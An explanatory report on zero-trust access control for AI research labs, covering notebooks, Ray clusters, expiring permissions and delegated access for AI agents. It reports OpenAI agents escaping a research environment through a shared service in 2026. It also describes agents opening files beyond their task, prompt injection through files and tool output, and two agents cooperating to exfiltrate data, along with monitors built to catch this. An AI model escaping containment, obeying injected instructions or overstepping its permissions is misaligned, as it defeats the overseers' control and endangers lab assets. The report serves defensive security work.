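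The notebook server may have its own credential. On BriCS machines without JupyterHub, researchers need a second route to notebooks, which BriCS describes in *Jupyter Notebooks*. The researcher starts a server as an ordinary job, finds its access token in the job's output file and connects through SSH. Anyone else who could read that file and reach the server could use the session as if they were its owner. The token shows only that its holder has a copy, so it is much weaker evidence of identity than the check on the browser route.

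On cloud platforms, a notebook often runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. Code in the notebook can usually get temporary credentials for this account from the platform without a password. The file may therefore contain no key to steal, but every cell and library the notebook runs has the service account's access.

When all of a team's notebooks use the same service account, every researcher gets every permission that any of them needs. If 19 researchers need only to read a public dataset and a twentieth needs to write checkpoints, all 20 can overwrite the checkpoints. Some platforms make this worse by giving their default account broad rights over a customer's whole project. The logs may also show only the account's name rather than the researcher's. A separate service account for each person and project would remove the excess permissions,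 but researchers would be denied access more often when an experiment needed something new, and would have to wait for somebody to change the rules.

Notebooks can avoid storing keys by fetching credentials at run time. Code in a cell specifies the dataset it needs, and a separate service checks the request and returns a credential that works for, say, 15 minutes. The file contains the dataset's name but no secret, so the researcher can share it safely. However, the notebook won't run when the credential service is down, and a four-hour computation must renew its credential about 16 times, which requires extra code or a library.

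Malicious code in the kernel could request the same credential or take it from memory. The short lifetime limits how long a copy stays useful, but 15 minutes may be enough to steal one file.

### Notebooks copied from colleagues

A notebook runs with the permissions of the person running it, not its author's. Suppose an intern writes a notebook that searches every folder it can open and summarises what it finds. Under the intern's account, it reads a few public datasets. When a senior researcher copies the notebook and runs all its cells, the same code also reads the checkpoints and may leave parts of what it found in the saved output, even if nobody intended harm.

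Flaws in notebook software can make it unsafe to open a notebook, even without running it. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) cites a flaw in JupyterLab, Jupyter's main interface, that let a malicious notebook run a script in the browser of the person who opened it. The study found no security problems in the notebook documents it examined, but found vulnerabilities in the software used to deploy them. It also found that developers had sometimes relaxed security controls on purpose, for example to avoid managing certificates. Some of these problems arise because Jupyter began as a tool for one person on one computer and is now used as a shared web service.

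A cautious reader would first run an unfamiliar notebook in a kernel with access to only one harmless dataset. This takes a few extra minutes and shows what the code tries to open, but it wouldn't expose code that does nothing suspicious until it finds something valuable. BriCS's *Using AI agents with Isambard* similarly tells researchers to keep AI coding agents on their own machines and review the agents' commands before running them.

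Restricting outbound connections helps when someone reviewing a notebook misses malicious code. If the kernel can reach only the storage servers and an internal copy of approved software libraries, the code may read a file but has no direct way to send it to an outside server. The restriction also means that researchers can't install a new library or download a public dataset until somebody adds it to the internal copy. Applying this rule to every notebook would probably drive people to run quick tests on their laptops, where the laboratory has less control. It makes more sense to allow controlled internet access for notebooks that use public data and block it for those that use sensitive data.

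### A public dataset and then a checkpoint

In a hypothetical example that combines these remedies, a researcher starts a four-hour notebook to study a public set of exam questions. The policy engine lets the kernel read that dataset and install public libraries. Two hours later, the researcher adds a cell that opens a checkpoint to see how the model answers the questions.

In an ordinary notebook, the cell works if the researcher's account can read the checkpoint. No component considers that the kernel has meanwhile installed two new libraries and has a connection to the internet. In the stricter design, the request goes as follows:

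1. The kernel has no credential for the checkpoint, so the storage server refuses the cell. The researcher submits a request that names the checkpoint and the project.
2. The policy engine treats this as a new decision. It checks that the researcher works on the project and that the laptop is healthy, and requires a touch of a hardware key. For the most sensitive checkpoints, the project lead must also agree.
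3. The engine approves the researcher but not the existing kernel. A credential given to that kernel would be available to everything already in its memory, including the two libraries.
4. Slurm starts a second kernel with reviewed libraries and no internet access. Its token allows it to read this one checkpoint for an hour.
5. The researcher runs the necessary cells again in the second kernel and saves the scores to a folder that accepts at most 10 megabytes per session.
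6. The second kernel stops after an hour, and its memory and token go with it. The researcher continues in the first kernel with the scores.

The third step is the most likely to annoy people, since adding a permission to the running kernel would save them the reloading. But closing the internet connection at that point wouldn't make the old kernel safe. A library already installed in it could copy pieces of the weights into an output, then send them out when the researcher opens the file somewhere with a connection.

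The limit in the fifth step provides much of the protection against theft. At 10 megabytes per session, moving a 3-terabyte checkpoint out through the folder would take 300,000 sessions. The limit does much less to protect a short secret, such as the description of a new training method, which would take up far less than 10 megabytes.

If approval takes 15 minutes and reloading takes 10, a researcher who makes five requests a day loses more than two hours. The laboratory should therefore require a new approval only when the requested data is more sensitive than the data already loaded in the kernel. Moving between two public datasets wouldn't need one.

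In this case, the policy engine could also refuse the checkpoint and direct the researcher to an interface that accepts the exam questions and returns the model's answers. The researcher could keep the original kernel and would probably finish sooner. The second kernel is for people who need to examine the weights directly. For the most valuable weights, even a second kernel may allow too much access. The SL5 draft bans notebooks inside its enclaves, which is easier to enforce than any rule about what a cell may do.

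## Permissions in experimental systems that change daily

In the notebook example, the policy engine already had records of the exam questions, the checkpoint and the researcher's project. In a busy research group, all three might be less than a week old, and an engine has no rule for a dataset that nobody has registered with it.

Rose and colleagues set out how an organisation should move from a guarded perimeter to zero trust. Most of the work comes before the system refuses anyone:

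1. List every subject, including the accounts that programs use, and the privileges each one holds.
2. List the organisation's assets, from laptops and servers to user accounts and certificates.
3. List the work processes, rank them by importance, and pick one to move first, preferably one where a disruption would do little harm.
4. Find everything this process depends on and everyone it affects, and write its access rules.
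5. Choose products that can enforce the rules.
6. Run the rules in a reporting-only mode. The system grants most requests and records them, and administrators compare the records with the rules and correct the rules. The system still refuses a few obvious cases, such as requests that fail multi-factor authentication.
7. Enforce the rules, watch the results, and start on the next process.

NIST's *Architecture and Builds* describes how the team behind its example builds used discovery tools to check what they had installed and to draft a first policy. The US Department of Defense has a guideline just for the discovery phase.

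If the lists are incomplete, the engine will mostly err by refusing valid requests, because it lacks the information to approve them. Rose and colleagues warn that "shadow IT", the systems that staff set up without the IT department's involvement, may become unusable under some forms of zero trust. They expect administrators to change the rules less often once the tuning is over. But a significant change, such as new devices, a major software update or a reorganisation, means revisiting the whole process, and a research group can easily make two such changes in a week.

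### An inventory that is never finished

If a research group creates ten new datasets, services or job types every working day, a four-week survey of its systems will be missing up to 200 of them by the time it ends.

Small gaps in the rules matter because one experiment makes many requests. An evaluation script might ask for a dataset, a checkpoint, several software packages, the experiment tracker and a folder for its results, and it fails if the system refuses any of them. If the rules correctly cover 98 per cent of valid requests and a script makes 40, the chance that all 40 succeed is

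0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45,

so more than half of the runs would fail. At 99.9 per cent coverage, about one run in 25 would still fail. (This treats the gaps as independent. In practice they probably cluster, for instance around one new dataset, so fewer runs would fail but some researchers would have a terrible day.)

In a group that changes daily, the rules may never settle. If the laboratory stays in reporting-only mode until they do, the system will record an intruder's requests but still grant most of them.

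A better answer is to list types of work instead of individual items. A new evaluation job needs no new rule if the policy engine can recognise it as an evaluation job for a known project and give it the access that all such jobs get. Rose and colleagues lean towards this approach. They accept that a complete census of assets may be impossible, and suggest that organisations learn to identify and assess new ones quickly. Types of work change much more slowly than individual jobs, but a group that invents a new type of experiment still has to wait for somebody to write its first rule.

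The advice to begin with a low-risk process is harder to apply in a laboratory, where the low-risk work is often the exploratory work, whose rules change fastest. The store of frontier checkpoints is a good place to start because it is what a thief most wants, and because it probably has fewer users with more predictable needs, so its rules should settle sooner. But wrongly refusing one request could stall the main training run, so the laboratory would need a careful reporting-only phase and somebody on call to fix the rules.

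### How permissions decay

Even accurate access rules become too broad over time, mostly because people are trying to be helpful. For example, a researcher might need one folder in the checkpoint store by the afternoon. No existing role covers only that folder, and creating one would take a day, so an administrator assigns a role that covers the whole store. The researcher finishes the work and forgets about the role, but still has access to the whole store.

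Exceptions last in the same way. Someone opens a network port for a demonstration, or lets a job reach the public internet because a package is missing from the internal copy. The person who asked for the exception would notice only if it were missing. Google gave each of its BeyondCorp exceptions an owner and an expiry date. People who change teams also tend to keep their old permissions, so a researcher who has worked on four projects may still have access to all four while working on only one.

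Administrators and developers often start with too much access. In many older systems, their accounts may have blanket permission to reach everything, according to Rose and colleagues, who say zero trust should leave these people enough flexibility to do their jobs. Logs and audits would show how they use their access, and they might have to meet a stricter standard for proving their identity.

The last kind of decay affects services that never had permissions. A researcher starts a test service without a login because only colleagues can reach it, but a later change to the network may let others reach it too.

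### Ray and the trusted network

Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines, is a large-scale example of what happens to services without a login. Its job interface is designed to run whatever code it receives, and for years it didn't check who had sent the code. The documentation told users to keep Ray on a network they controlled and to provide security outside Ray itself, but many did not.

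In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported the first known attacks on exposed Ray servers, which it said dated back to late 2023. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* explains that Anyscale, which develops Ray, considered the missing authorisation an intended feature. Some victims lost more than computing time because their Ray clusters had administrator permissions, which were broader than necessary and gave the attackers a way into the surrounding cloud or Kubernetes systems.

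In *ShadowRay 2.0*, published on 18 November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported a second campaign in which attackers hijacked Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency. They wrote that the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet had grown from a few thousand to more than 230,000.

These counts are uncertain. Elsewhere, the same article gives the later figure as "over 200,000", and a caption describes a tenfold increase, which would make the starting point closer to 20,000 than to a few thousand. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the rest as vulnerable or compromised. The number of victims in 2024 is also uncertain, since eSecurity Planet reports hundreds and Lumelsky and Elbaz report thousands. The growth itself is hard to doubt, though, and it came after the first attacks were widely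 publicized. A warning in the documentation evidently did little to keep Ray on trusted networks.

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, introduced token authentication, which requires users and machines to present a secret string. Anyscale called it the first built-in authentication layer for Ray's dashboard and internal interfaces. It was off by default. OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025), a security advisory from the following day, rated that default 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

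Ray's login was still optional nearly nine months later, according to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), an article on Anyscale's website. Two days before the article appeared, CISA had added another Ray flaw, already fixed in version 2.52.0, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. In older versions, a developer who ran Ray on a laptop and visited a malicious web page could end up running the attacker's commands. Trusting only connections from the laptop itself did not prevent this, because the browser that loaded the page ran on the same laptop.

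According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters on a user's own machine, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters, with an option to turn it off.

The token keeps strangers out but is weak by zero-trust standards. Every machine and user of a cluster shares the same token, so it proves only that someone belongs to the group. It doesn't expire or change while the cluster runs, so a researcher who left the company with a copy could keep using it if they could still reach the network. Unless the laboratory adds encryption, the token also crosses the network in readable form. Saglam still advises users to draw the boundary around Ray tightly, because every host and service inside it is in effect authorised to submit work, as in an implicit trust zone.

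According to Anyscale's *Introducing KubeRay v1.5*, KubeRay, the tool that runs Ray on Kubernetes, can generate a separate token for each cluster or job. A token that never expires does little harm if each experiment gets its own cluster that lasts only as long as the experiment, but it does much more harm on a cluster that 40 people share for a year.

Turning on the login will also disrupt work for a while. A machine without the right token can't join a cluster that requires one, so administrators have to distribute tokens before they upgrade. A researcher whose job fails the night before a deadline can turn the login off again by setting one option on every machine.

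### Rules written as code

To make the safe route quicker than that option, a laboratory can write its permissions as code. Suppose a researcher wants a Ray cluster for two weeks to grade a new model's answers. Instead of starting it by hand and asking an administrator for storage access, the researcher fills in a short file:

1. The file starts as a copy of the laboratory's template for evaluation projects. The researcher adds the project, an owner, the dataset, the checkpoint and an end date.
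2. A program checks the file. It rejects a request for the whole checkpoint store, a missing end date or a disabled login.
3. A second person reads the request and approves it.
4. An automated pipeline creates the cluster, its token, its storage permissions and its network rules.
5. Several times a day, the pipeline compares what is running with what the file specifies, and reverses any change that somebody made by hand.

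The pipeline can also maintain much of the asset inventory. When the fourth step creates the new cluster, it can add the cluster to the inventory with an owner and a purpose, so nobody has to discover it later. If the pipeline is the only way to create a service, the inventory can't fall far behind.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar process for its research infrastructure. Infrastructure teams keep the configuration as code, several people must approve a change before it takes effect, and automated checks enforce the expected configuration with every change, usually several times a day. An OpenAI job advertisement extends this to policy changes and lists the benefits as review, auditability and automation that staff can safely reverse. Reversal is the main advantage for permissions, because administrators are much less afraid to withdraw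 an exception if they can restore it in minutes when something breaks.

The project template largely determines a new project's permissions, because people usually keep the defaults. It can give every new project its own login and storage folder, and no internet connection. Red Hat sells a version of this for Ray, in which the platform applies the recommended security settings automatically.

Every project that copies a faulty template inherits the fault, so templates deserve slow, careful review. Reviewers can then check individual requests quickly. A reviewer who sees 30 near-identical files a day will stop reading them by the second week, so the laboratory would do better to approve standard requests automatically and show reviewers only the lines that differ from the template. Neither kind of review helps if an intruder controls the pipeline, which can create any permission in the system.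 OpenAI restricts who can create, open or trigger its infrastructure pipelines, partly because those pipelines have access to secrets.

### Grants that expire

A standing privilege is a permission that someone holds all the time, whether or not they are using it. An engineer who can open a checkpoint at any time but does so for only two hours a week uses the permission about 1 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, it is useful only to someone who has stolen the account.

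These privileges build up quickly. Suppose a laboratory grants 20 permissions a day, each needed for exactly ten days, and nobody removes any by hand.

| Lifetime of a grant | Permissions in force after a year | Of these, in use | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7,300 | 200 | 0 |
| 30 days | 600 | 200 | 0 |
| 14 days | 280 | 200 | 0 |
| 5 days, renewed once | 200 | 200 | 20 |

Most of the gain comes from having any time limit at all. Shortening the limit from 14 days to five removes only 80 more permissions and doubles the number of daily access requests. The time people actually need access varies much more than this, so it makes sense to take the end date from the task itself, as the Ray cluster's file does, and to reserve very short grants for the few resources that would be disastrous to lose.

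OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to handle access grants for its researchers and developers. Each resource has a policy, strict or flexible, that determines who can approve access to it. Storage that holds model weights requires approval from several people, and grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless someone renews them. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen account alone, because they would also have to persuade the approvers.

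OpenAI's AccessManager was also meant to steer researchers away from the broad, generic roles they would otherwise pick out of familiarity. As OpenAI described it in 2024, a researcher could search for a resource and GPT-4 would suggest roles that gave access to it. The researcher could reject a bad suggestion, and so could the approvers for sensitive roles. This seems a sensible use of a language model, since finding the narrowest of several hundred roles is tedious and a mistake is usually easy to correct. But the model can only suggest roles that exist, so if the narrowest role for a folder covers the whole store, even the best suggestion will be too broad.

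Expiring permissions are a problem for long jobs, because a grant can lapse on a weekend when nobody is there to renew it. The self-renewing workload identities described earlier solve this for a job's own access. For other grants, the system should warn the owner several days before they expire. Without warnings, researchers will learn to ask for the longest period the system allows.

Renewing access can become a formality. An approver who has repeatedly said yes to the same colleague will probably approve the next request without reviewing it, which makes the access a standing privilege in practice. Requiring a new reason for each renewal may help a little, but it is probably better to renew routine grants automatically while the project is active so that approvers can focus on unusual ones.

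### Unused permissions and emergencies

Some permissions, such as those of a backup program or a storage administrator, can't easily have an end date. For these, the laboratory can compare what each account is allowed to do with what the logs show it doing. According to Rose and colleagues, the reporting-only phase of a migration already reveals important accounts that the new rules would shut out and accounts with more privileges than they need.

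A cautious laboratory would identify permissions that have gone unused for 90 days and warn their owners. It would then suspend each permission for a month before deleting it, so that it can restore access at once if anyone complains. More detailed logs would let it narrow a permission instead of removing it entirely. If an account can read and write a dataset but has only ever read it, the laboratory can remove write access, and the owner may never notice.

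Logs are a poor guide to permissions that are rarely needed. The right to restore a backup may go unused for two years and then become essential. Logs can also make an unjustified permission look necessary, because they show regular use whether the user is a project that needs the access, a script that scans the whole checkpoint store every night for no good reason, or a thief. The laboratory still needs people who know what each project requires.

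Strict rules also need a way round them, or people will build their own. For the engineer in the hotel, whom the illustrative score locked out, emergency access would work like this:

1. The engineer requests an emergency role for the training run, gives a reason and touches a hardware key.
2. The system grants the role for one hour and alerts the security team and the run's owner.
3. The system records every command in a log that the engineer can't edit.
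4. The role ends after the hour, or sooner if the security team objects.
5. On the next working day, somebody who wasn't involved reviews what happened. If the same emergency keeps recurring, they change the ordinary rules.

The fifth step matters most in a system that changes daily, because frequent emergencies usually mean the rules no longer match the work. If a laboratory punishes people for using the role, they will request it less often and share passwords more.

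Reviewing emergency access afterwards cannot recover stolen weights, so the emergency role for a training run should let the engineer restart nodes, roll back to an earlier checkpoint and read error logs, but not copy files out of storage. If a repair requires direct access to the weights, a second person on call can approve it at the time, which may mean waking them and delaying the repair by perhaps ten minutes.

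### Stricter rules where the weights are

As with storage and notebooks, a laboratory should keep its strictest measures for its most valuable weights. In its 2024 account, OpenAI describes unreleased weights as the most important asset to protect, and accepts that some research needs exceptions, offset by other safeguards.

The rule works only if the system tracks where the weights are. A researcher may copy a checkpoint to a scratch folder, fine-tune it under a new name or convert it to another format, and each copy is as valuable as the original. The safest default is to give everything a job writes the strictest label of anything the job has read, until somebody lowers it. Without exceptions, every graph and results file soon has the label of a frontier checkpoint. Exempting small outputs, like the 10-megabyte folder in the notebook example, would remove most of the nuisance.

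Services that both kinds of work share are harder to deal with. A strict project and a relaxed one may use the same package registry, experiment tracker or login service. An intruder who takes over the registry from the relaxed side may be able to use it to reach the strict side. The registry holds no weights, so a rule based only on where the weights are would leave it among the least protected systems in the laboratory. Anything that connects to the strict side needs equally strict rules, or each side needs its own copy.

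### OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI publicly described its research security both before and after a serious failure in July 2026, when its agents got out of a research environment through weaknesses that included a shared internal service. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports what the company changed, and a technical report OpenAI issued later that month adds detail.

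| Subject | June 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of risky code | gVisor, an extra barrier around containers, for some higher-risk tasks | Mandatory virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code |
| Access to the internet | Denied by default, with a short list of approved destinations | For high-risk work, no direct or indirect access except through a cached service |
| Access by people | Expiring grants and approval by several people for sensitive resources | Fewer standing privileges |
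| Shared services | No specific measures | Removal of potentially vulnerable services; isolation, restriction or replacement of others |
| Testing | An outside penetration test and an internal red team, whose members play the attacker | The same approach, plus automated attacks by OpenAI's own models |

Much of the 2024 design fit NIST's tenets, including least privilege, time limits, network rules that blocked unknown destinations, and detection of unusual logins. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* also lists zero-trust architectures among the practices the company adopts with its partners. But the 2024 description concentrates on keeping people and stolen accounts away from the weights. The 2026 architecture is built more around zero trust's assumption that an intruder is already inside a job, a supporting service or a node, and it tries to prevent any single failure from opening a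 route to other systems.

The network rules changed in the same direction. In 2024 OpenAI relied heavily on private links to cloud services, so it didn't have to open routes to the internet and could keep its list of approved destinations short. In 2026 it counted private links and shared services among the alternative paths it had to restrict. A list of approved destinations restricts where a job may connect, but not where those destinations can connect in turn.

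In 2024 OpenAI already had a system, AccessManager, for granting access that expires, but two years later it still had standing privileges to reduce. The reason is unclear, because OpenAI hasn't said whose privileges it cut, or how many. The simplest explanation is that AccessManager put time limits on access to sensitive resources, while many other resources had none. The privileges may also have belonged mainly to programs, or have built up again over two years of rapid growth.

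OpenAI also moved faster than NIST's migration steps would suggest, and in nearly the opposite order. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. In effect, it blocked everything first and took inventory afterwards. That order is painful, but a lenient reporting-only phase was hardly an option after a break-out.

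OpenAI based its strictest rules on what a model can do as well as on where its weights are. These rules apply to all cyber-related work and to Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Rules based only on the weights would leave a gap, because an experiment with a capable model may need strong isolation even if nobody would bother to steal the model's files.

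OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but its figures don't show how much of this came from tighter permissions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, with safety and alignment work given priority. OpenAI's 1 September update, *Path to Astra* (2026), reports that the largest paused training run restarted on 28 August. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". During these weeks OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring and changing how it trained its models. It estimates that the monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

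Both accounts omit the effects that would matter most to another laboratory. OpenAI has not given the number of permissions before and after either set of changes, the typical wait for an approval in AccessManager, or the error rate of GPT-4's suggestions. These figures should be easy to extract from a system that logs every request, and they would show whether expiring grants slow researchers down by minutes or by days. The delays of 2026 are a poor substitute because they resulted from rebuilding a live research environment in a hurry. A laboratory that introduced the same controls gradually, with templates and a reporting-only phase, would probably have much shorter delays.

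On 1 September, OpenAI was still temporarily holding back some of its smaller experimental training runs, and it didn't say why. One possibility is that a large run justifies assigning a team of engineers to move it into a stricter environment, while a small experiment may have only one researcher and a script that will be different next week.

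## AI agents that request access

AI agents now do much of the work that changes daily in a laboratory. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic published its figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee the agents.

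The policy engine has to decide the agents' requests too. If every agent makes ten requests a minute, which is an assumed rate, the load is

30,000 × 10 ÷ 60 = 5,000 decisions a second.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August, or about 370 a second. The rate of access requests could be much lower or higher. A single decision to run a script can set off many requests, and if every decision led to 40, like the evaluation script in the earlier example, the policy engine would face nearly 15,000 a second.

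Computers can handle 5,000 requests a second. At 20 milliseconds per check, about 100 checks would be in progress at any moment, which several servers could share. People can't review requests at that rate. Even if the engine referred only one request in 1,000 to a person who needed 30 seconds to judge it, 150 people would have to be on duty day and night. An engine that wrongly refused only one request in 100,000 would still make 4,320 mistakes a day.

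### Borrowed logins and delegated permissions

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use its owner's login. If a researcher with clearance for projects A, B and C lends an agent their login to work on A for a day, the agent can open all three projects. It can probably also change or delete files in them, because the researcher can.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and let the researcher delegate a permission to it. Here the agent receives read access to A for eight hours and nothing else.

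| | Borrowed login | Own identity with a delegated permission |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can open | Everything in A, B and C | Files in A, to read only |
| When access ends | When the login or a saved key stops working | After eight hours, or earlier |
| Name in the logs | The researcher | The agent and the researcher |
| How to cut it off | Suspend the researcher's login, which also stops the researcher | Revoke the delegation |

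A laboratory could set up the delegation with standards that already exist. This is one plausible sequence:

1. At 9:00 the researcher, who has signed in with a hardware key, starts the agent and names the project, the task and the end time.
2. The platform gives this run of the agent its own workload identity. If 50 copies of the agent are running, each gets a separate one.
3. The policy engine checks that the researcher may read A and may delegate that right. It then enters the delegation in a register, with the researcher, the agent, the task, the permission and the end time of 17:00.
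4. The policy administrator issues a token that names both the agent and the researcher and lasts five minutes.
5. The storage server checks the token whenever the agent opens a file, and logs both names.
6. Every five minutes the agent needs a new token, and the engine consults the register before approving it.

To revoke the delegation, the researcher or the security team marks its entry in the register as ended. The agent's current token still works for up to five minutes, and then access stops. Access should end the same way if the researcher leaves project A, since people can't delegate access they no longer have. The storage server could cut off access faster by checking the register at every request, but a failure of the register would then stop all the agents at once.

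An agent with five-minute tokens renews them 96 times over the eight hours. For 30,000 agents, that is 100 renewals a second, which is small compared with the 5,000 requests.

An agent with read-only access to A can't save its results there, so the laboratory could add a separate output folder to the delegation. The laboratory also has to decide whether the agent may start other agents. If so, each new agent should get no more access than the first, its access should end by 17:00, and the register should show the whole chain back to the researcher. Otherwise, a new agent could keep running under a permission that nobody remembers granting.

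### NIST on software agents, in 2020 and 2026

The 2020 warnings about weak authentication and trickery concern programs that help run the zero-trust system itself. Rose and colleagues put another risk first: such a program may mistake harmless actions for attacks, or attacks for normal activity. They recommend regular retuning to correct its mistakes.

Authentication weaknesses apply equally to research agents, which can't tap a hardware key to log in. Workload identity suits them better than a stored key, which someone could copy.

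An attacker who tricks an agent into misusing its access is harder to stop than one who steals its credentials. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate permissions that is manipulated by someone without them. An attacker can do this to a language model through prompt injection, for example by placing an instruction in a file the model was told to summarise.

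In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents doing ordinary work inside organisations. Booth, Fisher and colleagues wanted systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the person it acts for, log what it does, and track where its prompts and data came from. They considered standards including OAuth, which governs the tokens that programs use to prove their permissions; SPIFFE, which can supply the workload identity; and SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts and so could help delete an agent's identity after its last task.

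Much of the concept paper consists of questions, several of which apply directly to a laboratory. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task. They ask how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than any one source and the user may have no right to see it.

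According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news article, NIST again argued against borrowed credentials and for short-lived ones in August, and added that long-lived keys can end up in plain text in configuration files and logs. One of the standards it mentioned, DPoP, ties a token to a secret held by the program that received it, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

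The August advice also covers agents that run on a person's own computer under that person's account. NIST expects people to keep using these agents but wants them confined, for instance in a strict container. BriCS's advice to keep coding agents on users' own machines protects the shared supercomputer, but an agent may still have free access to the laptop, including any keys saved there.

In October NIST published ten design principles for AI agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the February paper had drawn more than 600 responses. The principles require each agent to have an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also require a record of the agent's actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledged that current standards and technology don't fully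 meet every principle, so a laboratory that adopts the principles now will have to build some of the parts itself.

An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. In the example, the agent might conclude, perhaps with good reason, that it needs project B. The storage server should still refuse, because the register doesn't give the agent permission to open it. That way, the limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction such as "do not open project B".

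### An authorised agent can still act outside its task

Delegation does not prevent misuse within the permission it grants. An agent assigned to count the mislabelled examples in one dataset can open every other file in the project if it has read access to the whole project. It might do so because it is following a planted instruction, has misunderstood the task, or is pursuing an aim of its own. In each case the agent presents a valid identity and token, so the policy engine approves the request.

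Organisations need to tell these causes apart when they investigate. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes US government guidance on training and evaluation, also from October 2026, that uses the term "control incident" only for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The cause matters less for access control, because a refused file stays closed whatever the agent's reason for requesting it.

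A contextual trust algorithm compares a request with the requester's past behaviour, but a newly started agent has none. Earlier agents' behaviour may offer little guidance either, if yesterday's agent wrote documentation and today's analyses a dataset. The laboratory can instead compare the agent's actions with the description of its task.

### Checking behaviour against declared limits

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to check whether an AI agent's actions on a computing cluster fit its job. They call this method behavioural attestation. Ordinary attestation instead checks which software a machine has loaded.

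Before an agent starts, the AEGIS system gives it a profile of what it may do. The profile lists the files the agent may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may use, and how much data it may read or send. It can also limit running time and restrict the exchange of data between projects or between agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's Slurm job number, so nobody can substitute a more permissive profile. A user can write the profile by hand, start from a template, or let a language model derive it from the task description.

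The checks then run in a loop:

1. A small program in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, makes a network connection or starts another program.
2. Once a second, software on the node signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also looks for links between agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads, because together they might move data in a way that neither does alone.
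4. If it finds a violation, the system responds through Slurm according to severity. It can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, suspend the job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

In NIST's terms, the verifier acts as a policy engine that keeps reviewing its access decision after the session begins. Li and colleagues' design mostly follows NIST's sixth zero-trust tenet, but it reassesses the agent's conduct as well as its identity.

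The tests covered four kinds of attack. In the first, a data file on shared storage contains hostile instructions. In the second, another user's job leaves such instructions in a temporary folder on the same node. In the third, a compromised tool includes instructions in its output. In the fourth, two agents cooperate to move data out.

One set of tests ran the working AEGIS system on a single 256-core server, with three trials of each attack. AEGIS detected every attack, typically after about half a second. Most of this delay occurred because AEGIS checked once a second and the attacks began midway between checks. With checks every 100 milliseconds, the delay fell to about 50 milliseconds, and with checks every ten seconds, it rose to five seconds.

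Li and colleagues used a second set-up, a controlled program that replays fixed sequences of actions, to see which parts of the system were responsible for the results.

| Version of the system | Attacks detected, out of four |
|---|---|
| All checks | 4 (100%) |
| All checks except signatures of known hostile instructions | 3 (75%) |
| Limits on file locations only | 0 (0%) |

The paper attributes the 75 per cent to constraints alone and the rest to signatures, which recognise known patterns of injected text. That description is generous, because the 75 per cent version still had limits on data volume, a check for sensitive files and the comparison between agents. Removing any one of those instead of the signatures also let one attack through. On this evidence, a laboratory that wrote only a list of permitted folders would have caught none of the attacks.

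The percentages are also based on four attacks, so each attack counts for 25 percentage points. Li and colleagues built the attacks themselves, knowing what their system checks, and set up the rival defences for comparison. Three rivals caught two attacks each, and the fourth caught none. An outside team using its own attacks might rank the defences differently.

The overhead looks modest. At one check a second, the verifier used about 0.04 per cent of the processor's capacity. In the worst case, the recording program made a continuous stream of file reads take 28 per cent longer and one of file openings 24 per cent longer, but few programs only read or open files. In the controlled study, total overhead for a mixed workload rose from 1.1 per cent with ten agents to 4 per cent with 500. Anthropic's platform has 60 times that many agents, and Li and colleagues say their single central verifier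 isn't the final design for very large systems.

The test for false alarms used six legitimate workflows containing 42 actions, including a training pipeline and two agents working together with permission. The system raised no alerts. The actions weren't a random sample of an agent's work, but even if they had been, zero alerts in 42 would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent. Anthropic's figures imply that an agent takes an action roughly every 80 seconds on average, or 360 in an eight-hour day, so the test covers about an hour of one agent's work.

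Behavioural attestation detects an attack only after the agent has acted. In the controlled tests, all four attacks hijacked the agent and sent some data out, though never more than 521 bytes. That is enough to leak a password but negligible compared with the size of model weights. A half-second delay in detection would matter more if the agent had a fast outside connection, since a 10-gigabit link can carry 625 megabytes in that time. Behavioural attestation therefore works best with a separate limit on outgoing data.

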